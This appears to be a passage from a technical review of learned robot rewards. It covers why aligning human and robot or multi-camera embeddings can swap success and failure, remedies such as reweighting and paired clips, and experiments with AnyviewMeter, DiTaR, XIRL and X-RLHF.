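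Zhao and colleagues construct a version with numbers on a line. Human frames lie evenly between −1 and 0, with successes in the right half. Robot frames lie evenly between 1 and 2, with successes in the left half. Predicting success between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both sets perfectly. Shifting the human frames up by 1 and the robot frames down by 1 aligns the two distributions, so both fill the interval from 0 to 1, but human successes now lie above 0.5 and robot successes below it. Any classifier is then wrong about exactly one domain at each point, so its error rates on the two domains always sum to 1. The alignment caused these errors, since a perfect rule existed before the shift.

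Their upper bound on the robot's error is the sum of three terms: the error on human data, the distance between the two distributions of embeddings, and the average disagreement between the correct labels that the two domains assign to the same embedding. Domain confusion reduces the second term but may increase the third. The swap fails because of the third term, which is 1 while the other two are 0.

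In *DIRL*, Tanwani (2020) calls this failure cross-label matching and demonstrates it on synthetic two-dimensional data. The number of possible wrong matches grows with the number of stages in the task. If a task has five equally common stages and each forms its own cluster, there are 120 ways to pair the human clusters with the robot clusters. All 120 align the marginal distributions perfectly, but only one matches every human stage to the same robot stage.

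These constructions prove that a swap is possible, but not that it is common. A shared network may more easily learn to map two pictures of a cup on a shelf to similar embeddings than to match either one with a picture of a cup on a table. But that tendency comes from the architecture and the images, and the alignment objective doesn't enforce it. It should be weakest when the body fills most of the frame and the object is small.

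### The learner's success rate keeps changing

In digit recognition, both collections of images stay fixed, but a learning robot produces new footage after every policy update, so b changes throughout training. If the human footage shows 50% success and marginal alignment is perfect, the total error is at least 0.4 when the robot succeeds in 10% of frames and at least 0.2 at 30%. The minimum reaches zero only at 50%, where the robot's success rate matches that of the human footage, and rises again to 0.3 if the robot improves to 80%.

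The right proportion of failures in the human footage changes during training, so footage that a designer chooses to match the learner at the start will not match it later. Many systems also train on stored experience. Cetin and Celiktutan keep up to 100,000 of the learner's observations in their harder tasks and discard the oldest when the store is full, so the relevant b describes a mixture of past policies, not the current one.

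Errors in the reward also affect which data the robot collects next, whereas a wrong prediction in ordinary domain adaptation doesn't change the next batch of images. If the classifier rewards a cup held beside the shelf, the policy will produce more such frames, and true successes may stay rare. The encoder then trains again on footage with the same imbalance.

Cetin and Celiktutan varied the limit on domain information in their reacher and pendulum tasks and estimated how much information the embedding carried about the true reward. The estimate was lower when the limit was tighter, as expected from their argument against removing all domain information.

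### What extra information can resolve the ambiguity?

Labelled robot frames are the most direct remedy. With labels in both domains, a system can train a separate domain classifier for each level of progress and confuse each one, so that successes match successes and failures match failures. Tachet des Combes and colleagues bound the error when this conditional alignment is exact. A classifier then has the same error rate on robot successes as on human successes, and likewise for failures, so its overall error in either domain can't exceed its worst error rate on any one class of human frames. If that worst rate is 5%, the two domains' errors sum to at most 0.1, even with success rates of 50% and 10%, whereas marginal alignment would force a sum of at least 0.4. The bound is no use for a constant embedding, because its worst class has an error rate of 100%.

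Tanwani's system approximates this with a few labelled images from the new domain. It trains on those and the labelled source images, then predicts labels for the rest and keeps only the most confident predictions in each class. A further loss pushes different classes apart. For a mobile robot sorting objects from a cluttered floor, recognition accuracy after transfer from simulation rose from 26.8% to 91.0%. In object recognition, a person can photograph and label every class in advance. Using the method to learn rewards assumes that the labelled examples cover every level of progress and that the predicted labels are mostly right. Early in reinforcement learning, however, there may be no robot successes to label, and if the embedding has already swapped the classes, confident predictions will reinforce the mistake.

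Reweighting corrects for unequal success rates by changing how much each human frame counts. The weight for a class is its frequency in the robot footage divided by its frequency in the human footage. In the running example, human successes get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and failures get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted human footage then contains 10% successes, so matching the two distributions no longer forces errors.

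The robot's success rate is normally unknown, but Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the weights without robot labels, from

w = C⁻¹μ

where C is a table of how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs in the human footage, and μ gives the frequency of each prediction on robot frames. Suppose the classifier is right about 90% of human successes and 90% of human failures. If it makes the same kinds of error on the robot, it will predict success in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of robot frames. Solving the equation recovers the correct weights, 0.2 and 1.8. (With limited data, inverting C is numerically unstable, so they solve a constrained least-squares problem instead.)

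That calculation assumes the conditional alignment that the method is meant to achieve. If the embedding has swapped the robot's classes, the same classifier predicts success in 82% of robot frames, and the formula gives a robot success rate of 90%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the reweighted distributions gives conditional alignment if the embeddings form clusters, with all examples of a class in the same cluster in both domains. This assumption rules out swaps. The weights also require every class to occur in the human footage. If the robot often knocks the cup over and no human does, no finite weight can compensate for the missing frames. And because b keeps changing, the system has to keep re-estimating the weights.

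Paired clips show a human and a robot at the same stage, so they specify the correct matches directly and rule out a swap for the stages they cover. To make them, someone must already be able to get the robot through the task, usually by remote control, and must pair the stages correctly. The pairs fail as supervision when one body goes through a stage that the other skips, such as setting the cup down on a ledge to change grip.

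*EgoBridge* (Punamiya, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a policy-learning method, suggests a less demanding substitute. It trains one policy on robot demonstrations and on recordings from people wearing camera glasses that also track their hands. It pairs each robot sample with the closest human movement in the training batch, using dynamic time warping, which compares two movements while allowing one to run faster than the other. These pairs are approximate. Optimal transport then finds the matching between the two sets of embeddings with the lowest total penalty, and *EgoBridge* sharply reduces the penalty for matching paired samples to encourage those matches.

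Punamiya and colleagues tested a real robot on putting a toy in a drawer and closing it. It succeeded 47% of the time with their method, 33% with marginal alignment by ordinary optimal transport and 22% with no alignment. For drawer positions that appeared only in the human data, the rates were 33%, 17% and 0%. Each of these rates comes from two attempts at each of six drawers, so the gap between 33% and 17% is two successes. Wrong pairs can be worse than none. When the pairs were chosen by comparing movements step by step, without allowing for speed, success on the familiar drawers fell below the rate with no alignment.

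A reward learned this way would depend on similar movements indicating similar progress, but a hand makes almost the same movement whether it lifts an empty cup or nothing. The method also needs hand positions, which ordinary video doesn't provide directly.

Methods based on temporal cycle-consistency use temporal order to match frames without labels or action data. If every video starts with the cup on the table and ends with it on the shelf, matching the robot's table frames to the human's shelf frames would make the robot's videos run backwards relative to the human ones. These methods assume that both bodies go through corresponding stages in the same order. That assumption fails for early exploration, where the last frame may show no more progress than the first, and for attempts that undo earlier work.

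Failures from both domains fix one row of the table. If a system knows which robot frames are failures and matches them to human failures, the complete swap is no longer possible. Cetin and Celiktutan's recordings of random movement in both domains come closer to this than the failure examples used by Stadie and colleagues, which came only from the demonstrator's domain. Removing the random-movement recordings lowered the score from 0.860 to 0.578 on reacher with a different body and appearance, and from 0.901 to 0.677 on pusher. It made little difference on the pendulum, where the score fell from 0.918 to 0.887. The recordings also served as extra examples of non-expert behaviour, so the match between domains may not explain the whole effect.

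This remedy depends on failures being similar in both domains. A person asked to fail may carry the cup to the shelf and let it slip at the last moment, while an untrained gripper never touches it. Matching those frames trains the encoder to discard most of the progress between table and shelf. If the training data contain no robot successes, matching failures also doesn't determine where a robot success will land in the embedding space.

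### A parallel from policy learning

Research on policies also casts doubt on forcing human and robot embeddings to agree. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) considers an encoder that gives the same embedding to a human image and a robot image of the same object in the same position. A shared, deterministic network that turns embeddings into actions must then output the same action for both images. But people doing everyday tasks don't move the way the robot should, so that action will be wrong for at least one of the images.

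Li and colleagues let parts of the network specialise in one body. Across six tasks on a real robot, with little robot data, their policy succeeded 41.5% of the time on average, against 17.5% when both bodies shared the networks that process actions and 12.0% with no human data. The alignment method of Punamiya and colleagues reached 16.6%, but this comparison does not isolate the alignment loss, because the method also required a different image-processing design, which reached 14.7% without the loss. Li and colleagues think natural human motion differs too much from the robot's for similarity of movement to identify good pairs.

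This argument is about actions, and it does not apply to a reward that depends only on where the cup is. It does apply to a reward that measures progress by the time or movement still required, because a hand may take one second to move a cup from a ledge to the shelf, while a gripper may take ten. Li and colleagues can give each body its own output network because their robot demonstrations include the correct actions. A separate output network for the robot's reward would need robot frames with known rewards, and transferring the reward was meant to avoid collecting those.

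## What makes a reward independent of the camera?

A reward can give the same score from different cameras only if each camera shows what the score depends on. When they do, differences in viewpoint are easier to handle than differences in embodiment, because two cameras can film the same execution at once. Frames with the same timestamp show the same task progress, so nobody has to judge which frames correspond, whereas frames of a hand and a gripper never match this exactly.

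In manipulation, the camera often doesn't show enough to judge the task, because the arm or the object blocks its view. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, labelled 1,117 videos of real robots by whether they showed enough evidence. The evidence was sufficient in 715 videos, partial in 374 and insufficient in 28.

### One blocked camera can spoil a clear one

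Recall the camera whose view of the shelf the gripper blocks, so that a cup resting on the shelf (state w₁) and a cup held just above it (state w₂) look identical. Call it camera A, and let camera B show the gap from the side. Let r(A, w) be the reward for camera A's image of state w. Invariance requires

r(B, w₁) = r(A, w₁) and r(B, w₂) = r(A, w₂).

The two images from camera A are identical, so the right-hand sides are equal, and therefore r(B, w₁) = r(B, w₂). When occlusion hides the gap from one camera, a strictly invariant reward must ignore the gap in every other view too, even in images that show it clearly.

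Without the invariance requirement, the reward can be correct for camera B but still not for camera A, whose image is the same in w₁ and w₂. If progress is 1 in w₁ and 0 in w₂, any score x between 0 and 1 for that image is wrong by 1 − x in w₁ and by x in w₂. If the two states are equally common, the average error is 0.5 whatever the value of x. A model trained to minimise squared error would then output 0.5, the same score it would give an image that clearly shows a half-finished task.

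One solution is to compute the reward from several views together, so that a clear view can make up for unclear ones. Another is to give no score when the available views are not good enough. Invariance then applies only to views that are sufficient for a judgement.

### Learning from simultaneous frames

In 2017, Sermanet and colleagues turned simultaneous frames into a training signal in *Time-Contrastive Networks*. Their network trains on triplets of images. The anchor is a frame from one camera, the positive is the other camera's frame from the same moment, and the negative is a frame from the anchor's camera at a different time. With z_a, z_p and z_n as the three embeddings, the loss is

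max( 0, ‖z_a − z_p‖² − ‖z_a − z_n‖² + α ).

The loss reaches zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by a margin α. The anchor has the same background and camera angle as the negative, but shares only the moment in time with the positive. To lower the loss, the network has to discard features specific to the camera view and keep those that change over time.

The trained network then embeds each frame of a demonstration and each frame of the learner's attempt, and the reward at each step falls as the distance between the two embeddings grows. The demonstrator's pose changes over time along with the position of the cup, so the loss removes information about the camera viewpoint but not necessarily about the demonstrator's body. Klein and colleagues also note the practical drawback that every training execution needs perfectly aligned recordings from all the viewpoints.

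Blocked views distort this training. If a blockage makes camera A's images at two moments identical, the anchor and the negative have the same embedding, so the loss cannot fall below α. The loss is smallest when camera B's frame also has that embedding, which pulls B's frames from both moments towards a single point. Triplets anchored in camera B push those frames apart again, and the trained embeddings are a compromise between the two effects.

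*Imitation from Observation* (Liu et al., 2018) instead translates the demonstration into the learner's scene. The model takes a demonstration frame and the first frame of the learner's scene, and predicts how the demonstrated moment would look there. Liu and colleagues call the difference between the two scenes, including the viewpoint, context. They train the model on time-aligned demonstrations from different contexts, with three losses. The first compares the predicted image with the real one, the second makes the encoder keep enough information to rebuild images, and the third keeps the translated embedding close to the embedding of the real target frame.

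To compute a reward, the system translates all the demonstrations into the learner's context and averages the predictions. It then penalises the distance between that average and the learner's current frame, both in the embedding and in the image. The learner needs no second camera at this stage. But translation cannot recover what the original camera did not record. If the demonstration leaves it unclear whether the cup touches the shelf, the predicted image shows a guess about the contact.

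Shang and Ryoo separate the viewpoint from the state using two autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code and rebuild the image from it. They split each code into a viewpoint part and a state part. Two frames from the same moment should have interchangeable state parts, so the system swaps these parts and checks that it can still rebuild both images. Choi and colleagues' later method swaps codes between bodies in a similar way, but it lacks exact pairs, so it has no true image to compare with the result of the first swap.

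### Choosing which view to watch

Klein and colleagues prove a guarantee for a learner that chooses its views, but the guarantee does not hold when the reward depends on how features of the scene interact.

Suppose success requires a cup to be both at shelf height and horizontally aligned with the shelf. A side camera shows only the cup's height, and an overhead camera shows only its horizontal position. In the expert's frames, the cup is high and aligned half the time, and low and misaligned the other half. In the learner's frames, it is high and misaligned half the time, and low and aligned the other half. Each camera records the same proportions for the expert and the learner, even though the expert succeeds in half the frames and the learner in none.

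Klein and colleagues prove that the resulting relative loss of performance can be arbitrarily large, even when the views together contain all the information. The learner can still match the expert if at least one view shows all the features in each interacting group. In the example, a single camera that shows both height and position would be enough if the learner matches how often each combination of the two occurs, not just their averages.

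The learner also needs a way to find the useful views. In one of Klein and colleagues' strategies, it favours the view in which its behaviour looks least like the expert's, with a bonus for views it has rarely tried. Favouring dissimilar views steers it away from a camera that shows only black, where its behaviour and the expert's always look the same. In another strategy, it favours views whose features correlate little with those of other views.

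On a simulated two-joint arm with one fully informative view and five useless ones, choosing views at random failed, and favouring uncorrelated views worked best of the strategies tested. That strategy had done worst in an easier test on the same arm, with partial views and only one useless view, so the results don't support a general rule for choosing views. The learner also kept its chosen view for a whole demonstration and could not change position when something started to block the cup.

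### Telling the model where the camera is

Knowing the camera's position can make an ambiguous image easier to interpret. A gripper moving straight towards the lens hardly shifts in the picture, and a cube on top of another can look like a cube standing behind it. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) supplies this camera geometry to Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that predicts progress on a scale from 0 to 1.

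Each patch of an image corresponds to a line of sight. For a camera at position c, with d as the direction through the patch, six numbers identify the line:

(d, m), where m = c × d.

AnyviewMeter converts these numbers, called Plücker coordinates, into a vector and adds it to the visual features of the patch. They also help to compare patches from two cameras, because the quantity

d₁ · m₂ + m₁ · d₂

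is zero exactly when the two lines meet or are parallel. A nonzero value means that the patches cannot show the same point. Zero does not prove that they do, since the lines may cross in empty space or behind an obstacle. The version for several cameras starts training with a term of this form in its attention layers, which control how patches exchange information, although training can then change it.

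In single-camera tests, Tu and colleagues compared AnyviewMeter with a Robometer model fine-tuned on the same images without geometry. In a simulated task of picking up a cube, geometry reduced the average error in predicted progress by 14 to 27%, depending on the group of cameras. For cameras with a narrower field of view, the error fell from 0.117 to 0.092. Predictions for the same state also varied less between cameras.

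Some test cameras stood up to 61° outside the range of horizontal angles used in training. The gain there was no larger than within the range, and those groups of cameras were also used to select the final model. Only the narrower fields of view were new to both training and selection. The method requires calibrated cameras, and Tu and colleagues have not established how calibration errors affect it.

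### Using several views together

If a cup is hidden from one camera, another camera may show it, but geometry alone cannot. The simplest way to use two cameras is to average their scores, but this can make the predictions worse. On the cube-picking task, the original Robometer's predictions from its best camera had a correlation of 0.788 with progress. Averaging them with predictions from the worst camera reduced the correlation to 0.434.

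AnyviewMeter instead processes the frames from both cameras in one sequence. Robometer's usual attention pattern lets each part of the sequence use information only from earlier parts, so the second camera's frame could use information from the first camera's frame but not the reverse. Tu and colleagues change the pattern so that frames from the same moment can use information from each other, but not from later moments. The table gives average progress errors on four simulated tasks, with one camera in the same standard position throughout and the other at the angles furthest from the training range.

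| Task | One camera, fine-tuned Robometer | Two cameras, averaged scores | Two cameras, AnyviewMeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack cubes | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Camera geometry explains only a small part of the improvement with two cameras. On the cube-picking task, a model with the same attention pattern but no geometry reached 0.037. All these comparisons come from single training runs, with a separate model for each task.

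Tu and colleagues also recorded a real robot arm moving cups, with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. Processing the two views together reduced the average error from 0.103 to 0.081 on 46 test demonstrations. They assumed in their labels that progress rises steadily with time. The recordings contained no failed attempts, but they did include clips that had been reversed, frozen or partly rewound, which makes it harder to score well by counting frames. Nobody has yet trained a policy on AnyviewMeter's reward.

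*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does include real failures in its test of a reward model that compares images from before and after a movement. Tan and colleagues recorded 60 executions each of stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. The version with one view classified 83.9% of the 180 outcomes correctly, and the version with several views classified 92.8%, or 16 more. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to occlusion, for example when a hand covers the block during stacking.

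Liang and colleagues tested the same family of models on *RRM-Bench-1K*, a benchmark they built from the labelled videos to test whether models can tell if progress rises or falls over one-second intervals. They scored the models with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to rises and falls, accounts for both missed changes and false alarms, and equals 1 for perfect predictions. On videos with three cameras, the extra views raised the scores of four Robo-Dopamine models by 0.072 to 0.101. The models even scored higher with a poor main view and two other views than with a sufficient view alone. Part of the gain may be artificial, because in the one-camera condition these models received the same image three times in inputs meant for three different cameras.

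Using several cameras does not by itself make a reward independent of viewpoint. Liang and colleagues swapped the main camera with another in 18 clips, so each model received the same views in different roles. For all seven models tested, the predicted directions changed more often after the swap than in repeat runs with identical input. AnyviewMeter is also not guaranteed to give the same score when the cameras change order.

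### Turning a camera and moving it

Many viewpoint tests alter existing images instead of moving the camera. If a camera turns without moving, its new picture contains the same lines of sight, except at the edges. Software can imitate the turn by sending each pixel x to K R K⁻¹ x, where K describes the lens and R the rotation. This formula does not depend on the distance to objects, and it reveals no hidden surfaces. When a camera moves sideways, however, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and new surfaces come into view. Robustness to warped images is therefore weaker evidence that a reward is independent of the camera than robustness to new camera positions.

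In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on DiTaR, a system that uses neither paired views nor camera positions. DiTaR first trains a compact code to help predict later images, with a text instruction specifying the task. It then freezes that code, withholds the text, and trains a second code to supply the information the text had provided. Another network predicts the second code from recent images and the instruction. The reward rises when the observed second code fits these predictions better than it did four steps earlier.

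This training favors a second code that describes the task, but doesn't require the code to be the same from every camera. The predictor also receives recent images in a form that DiTaR has not separated into relevant and irrelevant parts, so the viewpoint could still influence the reward.

Li and colleagues compared DiTaR with ReWiND, a model that predicts task progress, on ManiSkill, a robot simulator. They applied synthetic turns of 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32 degrees. Relative to each model's original reward, ReWiND's reward changed 3.8 to 10.7 times as much as DiTaR's. DiTaR had the smaller change in 82% of videos at 4 degrees and in all of them at 24 and 32 degrees. They also rendered the same executions from a second camera, which changed the reward by 3.2% overall for DiTaR and 18.5% for ReWiND. This second test is more relevant to a new camera position, though it was done in simulation and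 with only one alternative view. A larger gap, 0.4% against 29.0%, comes from a single execution.

On MetaWorld, another simulator, DiTaR was much less stable. Turning the camera 8 degrees changed its reward by 28.3%, compared with 55.0% for ReWiND. Shuffling chunks of the video lowered DiTaR's reward by 28.9%, about as much as the turn changed it. A reward for training robots should respond far more to events than to a small camera turn. On real videos, the turn changed DiTaR's reward by 4.3% and shuffling lowered it by 7.0%.

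The comparison doesn't show that DiTaR's two codes caused its advantage. Li and colleagues trained DiTaR mostly on real videos from several large robot collections with different camera positions, but they trained ReWiND on expert videos of the simulated tasks. The more varied footage could explain part of the difference. In Stadie and colleagues' 2017 experiments, performance also changed with camera angle, even though they trained against a domain classifier.

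### When no camera shows the answer

Liang and colleagues designed part of *RRM-Bench-1K* to test evaluators when decisive evidence is missing from the video. They paired 347 videos that had a partial or insufficient view with sufficient views of the same executions, so the correct answers were identical and only the camera differed. Macro-F1 was lower on the poorer views for 24 of the 26 evaluators tested on single views. For RynnValue-8B, a model that estimates the time remaining in a task, it fell from 0.570 to 0.441. An evaluator that answered "rising" every time would score 0.474 on the whole benchmark, because about nine in ten changes are rises.

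A harder test used 22 videos that showed no evidence of the task. Liang and colleagues gave seven general vision-language models two frames and asked whether the task had moved forward or back. Six chose "forward" for 55 to 99% of the intervals. When the models scored a whole video at once, their scores stayed almost constant. That is more sensible than choosing "forward" when nothing relevant is visible, but the benchmark counted it as an error because the task was changing out of view.

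None of the evaluators could report that the evidence was insufficient. The instructions for comparing two frames required a choice even when the images were ambiguous, and the specialised reward models return a score for every query. The experiment doesn't show whether the same models would abstain correctly if they had the option.

Abstention is the right output in these cases, and it has to be distinct from a low score, which would indicate little progress and may be wrong. Liang and colleagues identify ProgressLM as the closest existing system because it can label a question unanswerable. But that label indicates a mismatch with the reference demonstration, not a blocked camera.

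Robo-Dopamine has an optional check with a similar effect. It estimates progress once from the starting state and once from the goal state. If the two estimates differ, it gives the new estimate less weight and stays close to the previous one. Tan and colleagues designed the check for unfamiliar scenes. It may also detect some blocked views, but two estimates from the same uninformative image can match and both be wrong.

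In reinforcement learning, keeping the previous estimate could also teach the robot to block the camera. Suppose the reward at each step is the current progress estimate, and the robot drops the cup behind its own arm when the estimate is 0.8. It continues to collect 0.8 for as long as the arm hides the fall. Giving zero for every hidden step would instead discourage useful movements that hide the cup, such as closing the fingers around it. If the designer only needs a reward for the final outcome, the system can wait until the robot has moved its arm out of the way, or take another view, before scoring.

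## Can aligning videos in time give a shared measure of progress?

Aligning videos in time can give different bodies a shared measure of progress if the videos all go through similar stages and end in success. A hand and a gripper do the task separately and at different speeds, so the timestamps don't show which frames match, and an algorithm has to find them. Temporal cycle-consistency, introduced by Dwibedi and colleagues in 2019, does this without labels for the frames or the bodies.

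### A round trip between two videos

In XIRL, Zakka and colleagues train an image encoder to match frames consistently between videos. They take a frame from one video, find the most similar frame in another, and then find the frame in the first video that is most similar to that one. If the embedding places frames by progress, the last step returns the original frame, and this is the result they train the encoder to produce.

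Let h₁, h₂, … be the frame embeddings of a hand video, and m₁, m₂, … those of a gripper video. The calculation for frame t of the hand video has four steps.

1. Give each gripper frame k a weight that falls with its distance from h_t: α_k = exp(−‖h_t − m_k‖²) / Σ_l exp(−‖h_t − m_l‖²).
2. Average the gripper embeddings with these weights: m̃ = Σ_k α_k m_k. This is the soft nearest neighbour. Choosing only the closest frame would be an abrupt step that gives the encoder no gradient to learn from.
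3. Compare m̃ with every hand frame in the same way, which gives a second set of weights, β_k.
4. Compute the average frame number on return, μ = Σ_k β_k k, and add the penalty (μ − t)² to the loss.

Training repeats this for many frames and many pairs of videos, from the same body or from different ones.

Suppose each embedding is a single number (Zakka and colleagues use 32). The hand video has three frames, with the cup on the table, in the air and on the shelf, and their embeddings are 0, 2 and 4. The slower gripper video has four frames, with embeddings 0, 1, 3 and 4. The squared distances from the hand's first frame to the gripper frames are 0, 1, 9 and 16. The first two gripper frames get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 and the others almost nothing, so the soft nearest neighbour is 0.27. Comparing 0.27 with the hand's embeddings in the same way gives the hand's first frame a weight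 of 0.95 and its second 0.05. The weighted average frame number is 1.05, and the penalty is only 0.003.

The table compares this encoder with three others, adding the penalties for all three hand frames.

| Encoder | Hand frames | Gripper frames | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records progress only | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0.005 |
| Adds 10 for every gripper | 0, 2, 4 | 10, 11, 13, 14 | 5 |
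| Gives every frame the same value | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Runs the gripper backwards | 0, 2, 4 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.005 |

The encoder that adds 10 tracks progress correctly within each video, but it has leakage. Every hand frame is closest to the gripper's first frame, and every trip from hand to gripper and back ends at the hand's last frame. With the constant encoder, every trip ends at the middle frame. Cycle-consistency therefore penalises a constant embedding, even though that embedding satisfies both marginal and conditional alignment.

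The backwards encoder shows that the loss alone cannot distinguish a match between two finished scenes from a match between a finished scene and an untouched one. A trip that starts in the hand video never uses the gripper's frame numbers, so reversing the gripper's frames does not change the loss. Trips that start in the gripper video are also unaffected, because they still return to their own starting frames. In practice, the encoder has to get the direction from how similar the scenes look.

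### From matched frames to a reward

Once the encoder is trained, XIRL needs a goal. Zakka and colleagues take the last frame of every demonstration, from all bodies, and average the embeddings to get z_goal. The reward for an observation with embedding z is

r = −‖z − z_goal‖² / κ

where κ is the average distance between the demonstrations' first frames and the goal. It only sets the scale.

In the example, both videos start at 0 and end at 4, so z_goal = 4 and κ = 4. The hand's three frames then get rewards of −4, −1 and 0. A scene from a third body that the encoder places at 3 gets −0.25. The reward is never positive, so over a trial of fixed length a robot does best by reaching the goal quickly and staying there. The backwards encoder would place the final frames at 4 and 0. The goal would then be their average, 2, and the reward would be highest with the cup in mid-air.

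Earlier methods often compared the learner at each time step with the demonstration at the same step, which penalises a body that moves slower than the demonstrator. XIRL only measures the distance to the goal, so a gripper can take longer or follow a different route. The encoder also stays fixed while the learner trains, unlike an adversarial discriminator.

### Sweeping debris with four bodies

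Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on X-MAGICAL, the benchmark that includes the sweeping task described earlier. It is a flat simulated world filmed from directly above. Its four bodies are a short, a medium and a long stick and a round gripper with two movable arms. To produce demonstrations, the researchers trained a policy for each body on the true reward, which is the fraction of the three blocks in the target zone, and kept 1,000 successful runs per body.

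The learned reward came from images, but the policies received the exact positions of the agent and the blocks. This separates the quality of the reward from the difficulty of controlling a robot from images. It also means the experiment covers only part of what a physical robot would have to do.

Zakka and colleagues compared their method with four main baselines. One measured the distance to the goal in the features of a network trained only to recognise everyday objects. Another was a classifier that separated the last frames of the demonstrations from earlier ones. A third, LIFS, pulled together the embeddings of frames from different bodies that occurred at the same relative time, which assumes that all bodies work at the same rate. These embeddings tended to collapse to a constant, so they had to stop its training early. The last was a single-camera version of Time-Contrastive Networks,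 which treats frames close together in one video as similar.

When the demonstrations included the learner's own body, policies needed fewer trials to learn with XIRL than with any of these baselines. In the main test, the encoder learned from three bodies and a policy then learned on the fourth, with each body held out in turn. XIRL again did clearly better than the goal classifier, LIFS and Time-Contrastive Networks. The results are reported as learning curves averaged over five training runs, rather than as single success rates.

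In both settings, policies also learned at least as quickly from XIRL as from the true reward. A likely reason is that XIRL's reward changes throughout the task. The true reward changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone, so it gives no credit for approaching a block or pushing it partway there.

Zakka and colleagues also tried SimCLR, a general method for learning image features, on the same demonstrations. It did poorly with the long and medium sticks, so training on several bodies was not enough without the alignment loss.

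The difficulty of the transfer depends on which body is held out. The medium stick falls between two training bodies in length, so an encoder may handle it by interpolation. Holding out the gripper is a harder test, because the encoder then trains only on sticks. The camera, background and blocks always stayed the same, so the experiment did not test invariance to viewpoint.

### Tests with real video

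Zakka and colleagues tested learning from human demonstrations on an existing task in which a simulated robot arm pushes a puck. They trained an encoder only on real videos of people doing the task, then used the encoder's reward to train the arm. The arm learned in fewer trials than it did with the task's own sparse reward. It also learned faster than in published results for Reinforcement Learning with Videos, a method that needs people to label pairs of matching human and robot frames. However, those results came from a different implementation of the reinforcement learning algorithm, which may account for part of the difference.

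This experiment involves a change from real images to simulated ones and from a human body to a robot arm, but it covers only one short task, and the policy again received exact positions.

Zakka and colleagues plotted XIRL's reward on a drawer-opening task without training a policy. In one failed attempt, the arm hit the drawer and never opened it, but XIRL still gave partial reward because the arm had moved towards the handle. They consider this an advantage because partial reward can guide early exploration. It also means the reward depended on the arm's position while the drawer stayed shut.

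Their X-REAL dataset is more visually varied, with 93 real videos of five pens being moved to a mug and then to a glass using nine manipulators, including bare hands, ski gloves, tongs and tweezers. A five-fingered hand took 10.8 seconds on average, while a pair of clamps took 38.1. In one example, a person left the pens in the mug, and the final reward was about half that of a complete execution. This is encouraging because the two scenes differ only in where the pens ended up. But the encoder had trained on all nine manipulators, and nobody trained a policy on the reward, so these results don't show that the reward transfers to a new body.

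### What the alignment assumes

The goal embedding is correct only if the last frames show success. If half the hand videos end with the cup on the floor, z_goal lies somewhere between the embeddings of a cup on the floor and a cup on the shelf.

Alignment also assumes that the videos share stages. Zakka and colleagues argue that even agents with very different strategies will pass through some common states. In sweeping, each body starts with no blocks in the zone and ends with three. Between those points, a gripper frame with one block inside may have no matching frame in the long stick's video. The round trip may still succeed, because the soft nearest neighbour can fall between two long-stick frames. The held-out results suggest that such gaps did little harm in this task.

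A difference in the order of stages is more serious. Suppose the hand rests the cup on a tray and then on a ledge, while the gripper uses the ledge first. An encoder can match tray to tray and ledge to ledge, and every round trip will succeed. But for the distance to the goal to shrink steadily in both videos, the tray must be further from the goal than the ledge in the hand video and nearer in the gripper video. An encoder that gives both bodies the same embedding for the same stage cannot satisfy both requirements.

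Pauses cause another problem. If the gripper stops for ten frames and nothing in the image changes, all ten have the same embedding, so every trip from them returns to the same frame number. The penalty is lowest when that number is the middle one, but it still averages 8.25. If the arm moves during those frames but the cup doesn't, the encoder can reduce the penalty by recording the arm's position. Cycle-consistency can therefore favour leakage during the parts of a task where only the body moves.

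### Training on failed attempts

Mattson and colleagues tested what happens when many demonstrations fail. They took policies trained on X-MAGICAL's true reward and made their actions increasingly random, then selected equal numbers of runs for each number of blocks swept in. Each body had 200 runs for training and 400 for testing. They trained rewards on runs from the gripper, long stick and short stick, then used those rewards to train policies for the medium stick.

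XIRL failed on the mixed data, where the medium stick could not get a single block close to the zone. When trained on 200 successful runs per body, XIRL consistently produced policies that swept in all three blocks, and it outperformed the true reward.

The alignment probably caused the collapse. If one video ends with three blocks in the zone and another ends with none, matching them from start to finish makes failure look like success. In a failed run that Mattson and colleagues plotted, the learned reward rose sharply at the end, as this explanation predicts. Averaging failed endings into the goal was not the cause, because the researchers gave the method a set of genuine goal frames.

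They then tried several ways of using judgements about which runs were better. In X-RLHF, a network predicts a reward r(o) for each frame and trains on comparisons between pairs of runs. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of predicted rewards over two runs, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ).

Training raises the probability of the preferences in the data. The two runs can come from different bodies, and neither has to succeed.

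XIRL-Buckets keeps the alignment loss but sorts the runs into 18 groups by quality and aligns videos only within a group, so a complete failure no longer has to match a success. XTriplets trains an embedding on rankings of three runs, then applies XIRL's distance-to-goal reward. A goal classifier was another baseline.

The table gives the results for the medium stick. Kendall's tau measures how closely the learned reward's ranking of the 400 test runs matches the true reward's ranking. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no association and −1 means a reversed ranking. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the learned reward orders correctly.

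| Reward | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy | Policy trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful runs only | 0.78 | 0.84 | Best, sweeps in all three blocks |
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 0.85 | Good, but clearly below the best |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 0.71 | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 0.76 | Poor |
| XTriplets | 0.44 | 0.67 | Poor |
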